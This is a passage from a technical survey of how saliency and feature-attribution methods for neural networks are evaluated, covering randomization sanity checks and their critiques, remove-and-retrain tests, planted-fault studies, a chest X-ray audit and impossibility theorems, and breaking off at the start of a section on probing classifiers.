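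Both versions passed on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT further to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then randomized it in the same way. The median similarity between the maps before and after randomization was close to zero with or without the multiplier. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Integrated Gradients scores every number in the list, and adding these scores gives one score per word. An embedding has no outline that could show through in the map, and positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum, so the same method can fail on photographs and pass on text.

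The contrast between the image and text results is a good reason not to apply a verdict from one kind of data to another, but part of it may come from the choice of measure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for the images and cosine similarity for the text. When they used rank correlation on the images, it fell to nearly zero for both versions once the last layer was random. The averages also rest on only ten examples of each kind of data.

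They advise computing maps both with and without the multiplier and comparing the two, which is easy to do. This does not help with Guided Backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM, which failed for other reasons.

### Half digits and paired objects

The objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) does apply to Guided Backpropagation. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should mark the digit, and a map for an untrained network may well mark it too. If the two maps are alike, the cause may be the image rather than the method. Something similar could happen with ImageNet photographs, which usually have one centred object.

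Yona and Greenfeld put this in terms of causes. The task determines what the images look like, and it also determines what the trained network has learned. It is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of the network on the map. Their remedy is to consider several tasks in which the same image could occur:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S(x; M) is the saliency map for image x and network M, M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained network, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given image x. Adebayo and colleagues had in effect used only the natural task for each image. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks for which they knew what a correct map should mark.

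- In the half-digit task, they erased half of the digit in every second MNIST image, on average, and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. For a whole digit, the Guided Backpropagation map of this network looked clearly different from that of an untrained one.
- In the digit-and-shape task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99 percent accuracy. Each network's map marked the object it had to name.
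- In the paired-image task, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, one from a group of five classes (acorn, espresso, banana and so on) and one from another group of five (such as baboon and payphone). The correct label was always the class of the picture from the first group. A ResNet-18 that had learned this task, with an accuracy of about 77 percent, produced maps that marked the espresso and left out the baboon. Maps from a random ResNet-18, and from an ImageNet network without the extra training, marked both.

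The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed the check in all of these experiments. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

That conclusion depends on what one thinks the check tests. The experiments show that Guided Backpropagation responds to what a network has learned somewhere in its layers, which the corrected results of 2020 had also implied. But the networks compared in each of the three tasks may differ in every layer, so none of the tasks shows whether the later layers matter. A network trained only to find rectangles and circles can develop early filters that react weakly to handwriting, and a map controlled by those filters would leave out the digit. Nie and colleagues' theory predicts this, because in their account the trained convolutional layers select the parts of the image that reach the map.

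The revised criterion is also very easy to meet, since a clear difference on one invented task is enough. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that it may be too weak to separate existing methods, and they judged the differences by eye. The choice of images also cannot explain why the two methods originally gave different results, since both were applied to the same photographs and only the gradient's maps changed. Confounding by the task would be a sufficient answer only if those maps had changed for a bad reason.

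### Why noise scores best

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that gradient maps do well in the test largely because they are noisy, which would be a bad reason to do well. LRP does badly in the test, and five of the paper's six authors had co-written the 2015 paper that introduced it, so they had a stake in the matter. One of the five was Sebastian Lapuschkin, who then published as Sebastian Bach. But the core of their argument is mathematical, and anyone can check it.

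For a small patch A of one map and the patch B at the same place in the other, the formula is:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the means of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² their variances, and σ_AB their covariance, which is high if the patches are bright and dark in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fractions stable. Suppose both patches have the same mean, so the first fraction is 1. Let both variances be 0.04 and C₂ be 0.0009, its usual value for pixels between 0 and 1.

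| Relation between the patches | Covariance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.04 | 1 |
| Half correlated | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.01 |

As long as the covariance cannot be negative, similarity is lowest when the covariance is zero, and the weight test treats the lowest similarity as the best result. A program that ignored both the image and the network and output new random numbers each time would therefore get the best score. Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation and for a normalized squared difference, so switching to either measure does not help. They add that the gradients of deep ReLU networks are known to behave statistically much like noise. The same is true of gradient times input and, to a lesser degree, of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of changing the weights from the effect of noise in the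 method.

Running the random-number program twice on the same network partly answers this objection, because its two maps would differ. The gradient gives the same map both times, so any change in its map after randomization must come from the weights. But the test cannot show that the change is meaningful. Ghorbani and colleagues had found that slight random changes to a photograph replaced most of the pixels that the gradient ranked highest, and a map that sensitive would probably change after almost any alteration to the network.

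So the argument considerably weakens the evidence from passing a randomization test, but it weakens the evidence from failing one much less, because noise lowers similarity and the Guided Backpropagation maps had stayed similar after randomization. To defend those maps, Binder and colleagues had to explain why a faithful map should also stay similar.

### What the untouched layers pass on

Their second argument supplies one. When the test randomizes a network from the output down, it leaves the lower layers as they were for most of the way. One can write the network as

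f(x, θ) = g(φ(x), θ)

where φ stands for the untouched lower layers, g for the layers above them, and θ for the random weights in g. If φ does not respond to some pixel, then g never receives any information about that pixel. The output cannot depend on it, whatever weights g has. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel no importance before the randomization and none after it, and the two maps will agree there.

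If the lower layers ignored 60 percent of the pixels, the formula for shared zeros would give two unsigned maps with nothing else in common a rank correlation of 0.92. If the maps kept their signs, the correlation would be near zero, because the zeros would lie in the middle of the ranking.

Binder and colleagues illustrate this with a trained VGG-16 in which they randomized everything above layer 12. They computed LRP maps for photographs of a fish, a golf ball and a church, using five sets of random weights. The outline of the fish and the flagstick stayed prominent throughout, while the surface of the lake and the grass stayed blank. These pictures fit the proof only loosely. The lake is blank because it excites few neurons, but the lower layers would probably respond if the lake's surface changed, so they do not strictly ignore those pixels.

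For that looser case, they have a separate theorem. Take a single neuron with random weights that receives a group of strong inputs and a group of weak ones, each strong input being at least K times as large as any weak one. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it with a probability of at most

½ − (1/π) arctan(K/γ), with γ = √(number of weak inputs / number of strong inputs)

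For K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3 percent. With ten times as many weak inputs as strong ones, it is about 10 percent. So regions that strongly excite the lower layers will usually dominate the output of random upper layers too. The theorem covers one neuron, and only examples support extending it to a whole network.

Architectures with skip connections, such as ResNet, preserve even more, because these connections carry a layer's input past the layer and add it back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer in a late block of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits stayed correlated with their old values, and the LRP map barely changed. A map should stay the same when the output stays nearly the same, so this is a sound objection to randomizing single layers in such networks. It does not apply to the output layer, which has no skip connection around it, and replacing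 that layer had left Guided Backpropagation maps unchanged.

It is still an open question how similar a faithful map should remain after the upper layers are randomized. Binder and colleagues suggest comparing maps only at the pixels the lower layers respond to, or excluding what passes through the skip connections. Either change would make the test fairer, though they concede that the test would have to be adapted to each architecture. They also ask what practical purpose the test serves, since nobody deploys a network with random upper layers. One purpose is to identify maps that ignore the later layers, because such maps cannot explain why a classifier made a particular error.

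### Guided Backpropagation in an occlusion test

Binder and colleagues had come to doubt the randomization test because their own experiment produced the opposite ranking of saliency methods. They used the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images and three networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For each saliency map, they found the 30 patches with the highest average importance and replaced them one after another with the same patches from a blurred copy of the image. If the map is good, the class probability should fall quickly as the patches are replaced. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on all three networks.

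This is evidence that the failing methods find parts of the image that matter to the output. But a method could do well on this test without depending much on the network. Blurring changes an image most where it has sharp edges and fine texture, and hardly changes a clear sky, so a map that marks edges will pick patches that change a lot. The comparison did not include an edge detector, which would have been the obvious control. Averaging within patches may also put noisy maps at a disadvantage, because positive and negative values cancel.

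Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces unnatural images and that the results depend on how a patch is covered. Other researchers tried to address the unnatural images by retraining the network on them. The randomization and occlusion tests disagree, and neither is a neutral standard for evaluating the other.

Binder and colleagues (2023) stated their conclusion more cautiously in the version published at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, than in their preprint. In the preprint, they argued against using the randomization test to rank methods, while in the conference version they warned against relying on any single test. In both versions, they accepted that changing the weights should change the explanation, and they recommended using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization had an effect.

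### Two repaired tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test rather than replace it. Two of the four authors had worked on the paper with Binder. A first version, *Sanity Checks Revisited*, had appeared at a NeurIPS workshop.

| Test | Layers randomized | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Original | From the output down, step by step | Similarity of two maps |
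| Smooth | From the input up, step by step | Similarity of two averaged maps |
| Efficient | All of them | Complexity of the map before and after |

The smooth test deals with noise by averaging. It adds random noise to the image N times, computes a map e_i for each copy with the trained network and a map ê_i with the randomized one, and compares the means:

q = ρ( (1/N) Σ e_i , (1/N) Σ ê_i )

where ρ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. Hedström and colleagues found that the results settled at about 50 copies. As Binder and colleagues had predicted, averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look worse, while Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺-rule hardly changed.

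Averaging reduced the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, leaving around nine tenths of the gap. The noise that averaging removes therefore seems to explain only a small part of the differences between methods, at least when randomization proceeds from the input up. Hedström and colleagues also point out that the maps people use contain this noise, so a test that removes it first may overrate or underrate some methods.

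The efficient test does without a similarity measure. A network with random weights has nothing to report, so its map should be more disordered than that of the trained network. Hedström and colleagues sort the values of a map into bins and compute the entropy of the resulting histogram:

ξ(e) = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of pixels in bin i. The score is the relative rise after full randomization:

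q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

If the trained network's map has 90 percent of its pixels in one bin and 10 percent in another, its entropy is 0.33. If the random network's map spreads its pixels evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.39 and the score is 3.3. The score is zero when the two maps have the same entropy.

The measure ignores location, because a histogram records how often each value occurs but not where. If randomization moved every marked pixel from the dog to the sofa, the entropy would stay the same and the method would score zero, although its map had changed completely. A method whose map kept the dog's outline but filled it with more varied values could score well. The efficient test therefore avoids rewarding unrelated maps, but it no longer measures whether two maps look alike. The original complaint about Guided Backpropagation was that its maps looked alike before and after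 randomization.

Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient test to ten methods and a control that assigned importance at random, on four combinations of network and data set. The rankings differed strongly from those of the original test, and Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best throughout. The random control ranked lower than in the original test, as it should. In some settings, though, it still ranked above LRP with the ε-rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad by small margins, so the efficient test is not yet fit for ranking methods either.

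They also measured how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give nearly the same scores and ranking after slight changes to the images or weights, and different ones after drastic changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in 16 comparisons and was never the best of the three. The efficient test came first nine times and the smooth test seven times. However, the margins were often within the variation between runs, and each repaired test scored below the original in four of the 16 comparisons. A high score would mean only that a test is consistent, and it could still be measuring the wrong thing.

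According to Hedström and colleagues, the explanations from every method they tested changed to some degree, so every method passes if the test is scored as yes or no. This result depends heavily on the order of randomization. Guided Backpropagation relies on the early filters, so its output changes when randomization starts from the input or covers every layer. Randomizing the last layers while keeping the early ones exposes its weakness, but neither repaired test does this.

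### Two classes, one network

All these objections concern comparisons between two networks. Sixt and colleagues used a single trained network when they found almost identical maps for two classes, without randomizing any weights or adding a second task.

The noise argument cannot explain this result, because noise would have lowered the SSIM. The gradient's maps for two classes differed more, but some of that difference may be noise rather than information about the classes, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Keeping the signs does not help LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 either, because every relevance value it passes down has the same sign as the starting score.

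Binder and colleagues' argument about ignored pixels is stronger here. A pixel that the lower layers ignore should be blank in the map for every class, and a region that excites them strongly may well matter to several classes, so some similarity between the maps is correct. In a photograph of a cat and a dog in front of a bare wall, the wall should be blank in both maps, and both animals may appear in both. But the argument does not establish how much importance each animal should get. If the dog raises the score for "dog" and lowers the score for "cat", faithful maps must reflect that difference, yet the VGG-16 maps from LRP with α = 1 were practically the same. The illustration with the fish, the golf ball and the church cannot settle this question, because it shows only maps for the correct class.

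The occlusion test doesn't help either, for a similar reason. It tracks the score of one class per image, and most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so it would not penalize a method that returned the same map for all 1,000 classes. To penalize such a method, a tester would have to cover the parts of a two-object photograph marked for the second class and check whether that class's score fell more than the first's.

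Yona and Greenfeld's paired images come closest to a test of this kind because they contain two objects. However, their network had labels only for the first group of pictures, so it could output "espresso" but never "baboon", and it had learned to ignore the baboon. Guided Backpropagation could leave the baboon out of the map because the network's filters had stopped responding to it, even without using any information about the class the map was supposed to explain.

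## Since 2019: whether the methods that passed were faithful

The gradient and Grad-CAM both passed the weight test, but a method that output a network's weights in the wrong order would also pass. Testing whether a map marks the right pixels requires knowing something about the right answer beforehand. Since 2019, several groups have designed such tests by retraining networks on damaged images, planting faults, or building data sets that leave a network only one usable clue.

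### Removing pixels and retraining

Earlier removal tests had a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues had pointed out: a network may fail on a damaged image simply because it has never seen one like it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by training new networks on the damaged images. Their test, published at NeurIPS in 2019, is called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", and has three steps:

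- Compute a map for every training and test image, and rank the pixels by importance.
- Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the mean colour.
- Train a network from scratch on the changed images, five times over, and measure its accuracy on the changed test images.

A larger drop in accuracy means the removed pixels were more informative. Hooker and colleagues compared each method with a random ranking and a Sobel edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

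Retraining the model after pixels are removed greatly changes its accuracy. ResNet-50 classified 76.68 percent of intact ImageNet images correctly. With 90 percent of the pixels removed at random, its accuracy was 0.5 percent without retraining and 63.53 percent with it. Most of the drop in an ordinary removal test can therefore come from the images being unlike those the model was trained on. Hooker and colleagues also built a small data set with 16 inputs, of which only four were informative, and removed the useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this worst possible ranking look good, but with retraining accuracy held until all twelve useless inputs were gone.

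The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet after retraining, in percent. Squared SmoothGrad squares each noisy map before averaging.

| Ranking | 10 percent removed | 90 percent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 72.89 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.29 | 70.38 |
| Squared SmoothGrad on the gradient | 69.35 | 11.09 |
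| Squared SmoothGrad on Guided Backpropagation | 69.74 | 15.53 |

With 90 percent removed, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and ordinary SmoothGrad all did worse than random. Hooker and colleagues write that the first three did worse than random at every level, but their table shows Guided Backpropagation doing slightly better than random at 10 percent on all three data sets. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean, did far better than random.

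The signs probably explain part of the poor results. A signed ranking puts the pixels that count most strongly against the class at the bottom, so they are the ones left after 90 percent of the pixels are removed, even though they may be among the most informative in the picture. When Hooker and colleagues squared the basic maps, which removes the signs, all three did slightly better than random. In the weight test, by contrast, Integrated Gradients did well only with its signs.

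ROAR and the weight test also give conflicting results for Guided Backpropagation. On Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, the best pixel rankings came from applying squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad to Guided Backpropagation. Removing 90 percent of the pixels by either ranking cut accuracy to 5.2 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for squared SmoothGrad on the gradient and 38.1 percent for a random ranking. These results don't show that Guided Backpropagation explains why a network chose one class over another, because ROAR, like the occlusion test of Binder and colleagues, uses an explanation for only one class per image.

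### What a retrained network can still see

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the network whose maps are being tested. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that relies only on input x₁ when x₂ would work equally well. A correct map marks x₁, but when x₁ is removed, a new network learns to use x₂ and reaches the same accuracy, which makes the correct map look wrong. So a good ROAR score is stronger evidence than a bad one, whereas in the weight test a failure tells us more than a pass.

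Even a good ROAR score calls for caution. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps. If eight pixels form four identical pairs of neighbours, removing one pixel from each pair loses no information, but removing two whole pairs loses half of it. With a blurry map, ROAR removes neighbours together, so more information is lost and the map scores better. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a network can also learn from the positions of the removed pixels, for example by recognising a heron from the outline of the greyed-out area.

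This matters most for Grad-CAM, which Hooker and colleagues did not test. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that Grad-CAM ranked pixels well on the small images of CIFAR-10, while Integrated Gradients ranked them poorly despite satisfying its axioms. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result. Grad-CAM was among the best methods, whereas removing pixels by their Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranking did not lower accuracy until 70 percent were gone. The paper also suggests that smoothness may have helped Grad-CAM, because blurring the maps of the paper's own method, which had scored slightly lower, closed the gap. Grad-CAM does succeed in ROAR, but it is hard to tell how much of that success comes from its coarse grid.

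### Planted faults

A researcher who plants a fault in a network knows what a useful saliency map should show. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images in which every bird was pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network classified the backgrounds alone with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned to use them.

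Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from 15 methods with a mask that marked the whole background and none of the animal. Thirteen methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70. The gradient, which had passed the weight test, scored 0.62, hardly better than Guided Backpropagation, which had failed it and scored 0.58. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which had done best in ROAR, scored only 0.06 and 0.08, perhaps because squaring concentrates a map on a few pixels while the mask covers the background evenly.

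With a second mask, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and those two scored highest. But this mask was weighted by the method's own map of the bare background. An edge detector would probably score well on it, since it draws much the same lines behind the animal whether or not the animal is there.

Zhou and colleagues have a more basic objection. They trained a network on the same data and found that it did well with the background alone, the animal alone, and both together. The network certainly had the fault, but a correct map might also have to mark some of the animal.

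Other faults were harder to see in the maps. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the training labels, then compared maps of the same training image from a network that had learned the correct label and a network that had learned the wrong label. The SSIM was at least 0.73 for every method. In another experiment, they compared maps of clothing images from a network trained on clothes and a network trained on handwritten digits. The gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70, although the rank correlation between their pixels was nearly zero.

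They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend each network. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Participants rejected the other faulty networks more firmly, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

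### Faults that nobody is looking for

In practice, the user of a saliency map doesn't know what fault to expect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of images, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a network as spurious if adding the signal to other images switched its prediction to the planted class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if every signal did so less than 10 percent of the time.

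They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation using three comparisons:

| Comparison | What it is meant to detect |
|---|---|
| Spurious network's map of a tagged image, against a mask of the tag | Whether the map finds a known signal |
| Maps of an untagged image from both networks | Whether anything would alert a user who has no tagged image |
| Maps of a tagged image from both networks | Whether the map raises a false alarm |

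The methods found visible signals such as the tag when the testers knew where to look, but did less well with the blur. They could not conclusively reveal an unknown signal. They were also prone to false alarms, highlighting the tag for networks that did not use it.

The false alarms are the clearest evidence of unfaithfulness, because the maps mark something the network does not use. Missing an unknown signal is weaker evidence, because even a faithful map may look normal when an X-ray has no tag to mark (unless the network treats the tag's absence as a clue). No attribution rule can remove this limit, which comes from explaining one image at a time.

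A study with 200 participants gave a similar result. Without a warning about possible signals, none of the explanations tested helped people detect the fault. With a warning, only one method helped, and only when the signal was visible. That method measures how much a network depends on a concept chosen by the user. SmoothGrad, the only saliency method in the study, did not help. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was more positive, concluding that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown signals. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) used a planted signal that the testers knew and found that squared SmoothGrad improved on plain Integrated Gradients, as it had in ROAR.

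### Data that leave only one clue

To avoid ambiguity about which features a network was using, Zhou and colleagues randomly relabeled photographs of similar bird species by coin flip, so the birds could no longer help with the classification. Then they altered the images in the positive class, for example by adding a watermark or shifting the hue in one region. A network that ignores the altered region should get about half the answers right. On a test set of 200 images, its probability of reaching 95 percent accuracy by luck is below one in 10⁴⁰, so a network that reaches 95 percent must be using the region.

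This gives a known answer for the map as a whole. If s_i is the score of pixel i and F is the altered region, nearly all the importance should lie inside F:

Attr(F) = Σ_{i in F} |s_i| / Σ_i |s_i| ≈ 1

The region includes the place where a watermark would have been, since a missing watermark can lead a network to classify an image as negative.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks and kept the 70 with an accuracy above 95 percent. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, and two methods that query the network with altered inputs, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the image, while SHAP uses ideas from game theory to divide the output among the inputs. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 percent of the importance on regions that made up 40 percent of the image. A random map would have placed 40 percent there. The other 31 percent fell on pixels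 that could not have helped the network. None of the five methods came consistently close to 100 percent.

As a network learns to use the altered region, the importance a method assigns to that region should rise with the network's accuracy. This happened clearly only for SHAP with watermarks. The methods also detected some alterations better than others, and often detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before using a method on a real network, researchers train another network that has to rely on a known feature and check whether the method finds it.

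They also tested attention weights, which some researchers read as a measure of each word's importance. In a set of beer reviews, only the choice between "a" and "the" revealed the label. The network was more than 97 percent accurate, yet it gave these words 8.6 percent of its attention, close to their 7.9 percent share of the text.

These results count for more because no one in Zhou's group worked on the other tests. Been Kim co-wrote ROAR and both studies with planted faults, and Adebayo also worked on the medical audit described next.

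### Chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and one with boxes around signs of pneumonia. They measured how well each map located the abnormality by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. They compared the maps with two baselines. For the low baseline, they averaged all the outlines or boxes from the training and validation images into a single mask and used it for every patient. The high baseline was a network trained to find the abnormality.

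| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to localize | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Grad-CAM was not statistically significantly better than the average mask at locating pneumothorax, and it scored below the mask for pneumonia. XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, was the only method to beat the mask on both collections.

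The weight test ranked the methods in the opposite order. Arun and colleagues randomized the whole network and compared each method's new maps with the originals. A method passed if the new and original maps were less similar than the maps of two randomly chosen patients. Grad-CAM passed on both collections, while XRAI failed on both. Guided Backpropagation also passed, which is consistent with the corrected results of 2020. In the pneumonia images, SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients located the abnormality better with a random network than with the trained one.

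As in the earlier localization tests, a low score doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. The classifier may have recognized a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors had inserted to treat it, in which case a faithful map would highlight the drain. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps were not designed to outline abnormalities, but clinical researchers were using them for that purpose. For them, the finding is serious whatever its cause, and the recommendation to train a localization network instead is sensible.

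Grad-CAM also did badly with three-dimensional scans in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*. A radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them. Of these, 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. However, the paper promotes a rival method, and its test has the same difficulty distinguishing a bad map from an accurate map of a network that used other parts of the scan.

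### A theorem about adding up to the output

Some of these failures might come from careless use or an unlucky choice of data. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, later published in *PNAS*, prove that one kind of failure lies in the axioms themselves. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness is the axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, with a baseline distribution μ in place of their single baseline:

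Σ_j Φ(f, μ, x)_j = f(x) − E_{X∼μ}[f(X)]

where Φ_j is the importance of feature j. Linearity means that if f is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the importance that its own function would give it alone.

The problem appears even in models with one feature. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. Between them, model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Both outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, so every complete method assigns the feature an importance of 1. But increasing the feature a little would raise A's output and lower B's. The gradient at the input reflects this difference, since it is 0.5 for A and −1 for B.

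To generalize this, Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know how the output behaves when feature j moves by at most δ. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, g⁽⁰⁾ and g⁽¹⁾, perhaps "rising" and "falling", and decides between them from the importance scores by any rule h. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping g⁽⁰⁾, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly switching to g⁽¹⁾, each taken for the least favourable network with that behaviour. The theorem is

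specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the scores can beat that trade-off.

The theorem assumes that feature j can vary around x and that part of the baseline distribution lies outside the range the user cares about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with a piecewise linear function further away, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. The proof adjusts the function far from x until the importance score is the same for different behaviours near x. Linear models are not rich enough for this, and most methods describe them correctly.

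Requiring a method to succeed on the least favourable network is severe, since training may never produce such a network. Bilodeau and colleagues reply first with the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. With suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the slope for between a quarter and half of these models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were also close to guessing on images.

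The arithmetic of Integrated Gradients is still correct under the theorem. An importance of 1 for both A and B measures how far the output lies above the baseline, but it doesn't predict what a small change would do. People do use attribution scores to judge the effects of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values (the scores that SHAP approximates) near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

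Their result still allows direct tests of whether a model responds to a feature. The gradient can always detect sensitivity to a sufficiently small change. Larger changes can be tested by altering the feature at random many times and checking the output. If the output cannot change faster than some known rate, any response must span a range of feature values, so enough random changes will find it. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect a response more than 90 percent of the time without false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method is practical for checking a particular suspicion but not for mapping a whole photograph.

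### Attribution methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still have no agreed way to rank these methods. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the ranking in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on what replaces a removed pixel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness. One checks whether the scores add up to the change in output, which every complete method passes automatically. Integrated Gradients would therefore score perfectly on that measure, even though it would do little better than random guessing on the questions that Bilodeau and colleagues asked.

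*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of faithfulness. First, the scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input. Second, the network must have been trained on such changes. The paper argues that gradient methods fail the first condition because they describe smaller changes than people have in mind, and that methods based on altered inputs fail the second. ROAR tried to meet the second condition by retraining, but this meant evaluating a different network. Training a network on masked inputs from the start would avoid this problem, but it does not help with existing networks.

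Researchers have since moved from applying these methods to pixels to applying them to the internal features of language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few learned items. The researchers then strengthened or weakened each feature and measured the effect. The importance scores correlated with the size of the effect at about 0.26 in a linear setting and 0.28 in a nonlinear one. They did not significantly predict the direction of the effect in either setting, but the plain weights of a probe did in the linear setting, with a correlation of 0.41.

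## 2016 to 2019: probing results and the control-task critique

The best-known early probing studies used probes to test whether networks trained to translate text or predict the next word had also learned grammar. High probe accuracy seemed to show that they had, but other researchers later found that probes could also score well on untrained networks and on random labels.

### From activations to a claim about knowledge

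Researchers studying language ran labelled sentences through a trained network, the encoder, and saved its activations as one vector for each word or sentence. They trained a probe to predict the label from that vector alone, then compared the probe's accuracy on new sentences with a baseline, such as always guessing the most common label.

The simplest probe is a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), where h is the saved vector and only W and b are trained. Some researchers instead used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds one or more hidden layers between the vector and the output. An MLP can find patterns that a linear probe misses, but it can also memorize more.

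Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, drew a conclusion only from a probe's failure. They wrote that if no classifier can predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode that property in a useful way. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, also drew a conclusion from success. They wrote that if a probe can predict the tense of a sentence, the encoder is storing readable information about tense. That is true in a weak sense, since the vector is the probe's only input. But the vector may only identify the words, and the probe itself may have learned which words go with which tense.

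Alain and Bengio described a related puzzle in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. If X is an image, Y the activations of one layer and Z those of a later layer, information theory guarantees that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Later layers can therefore only lose information about the image, yet probes usually do better on them. So a probe's accuracy shows how easily a classifier can use the information in a layer, not how much information is there.

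### Three early studies

| Study | Venue and track | Probe | Untrained network as a baseline |
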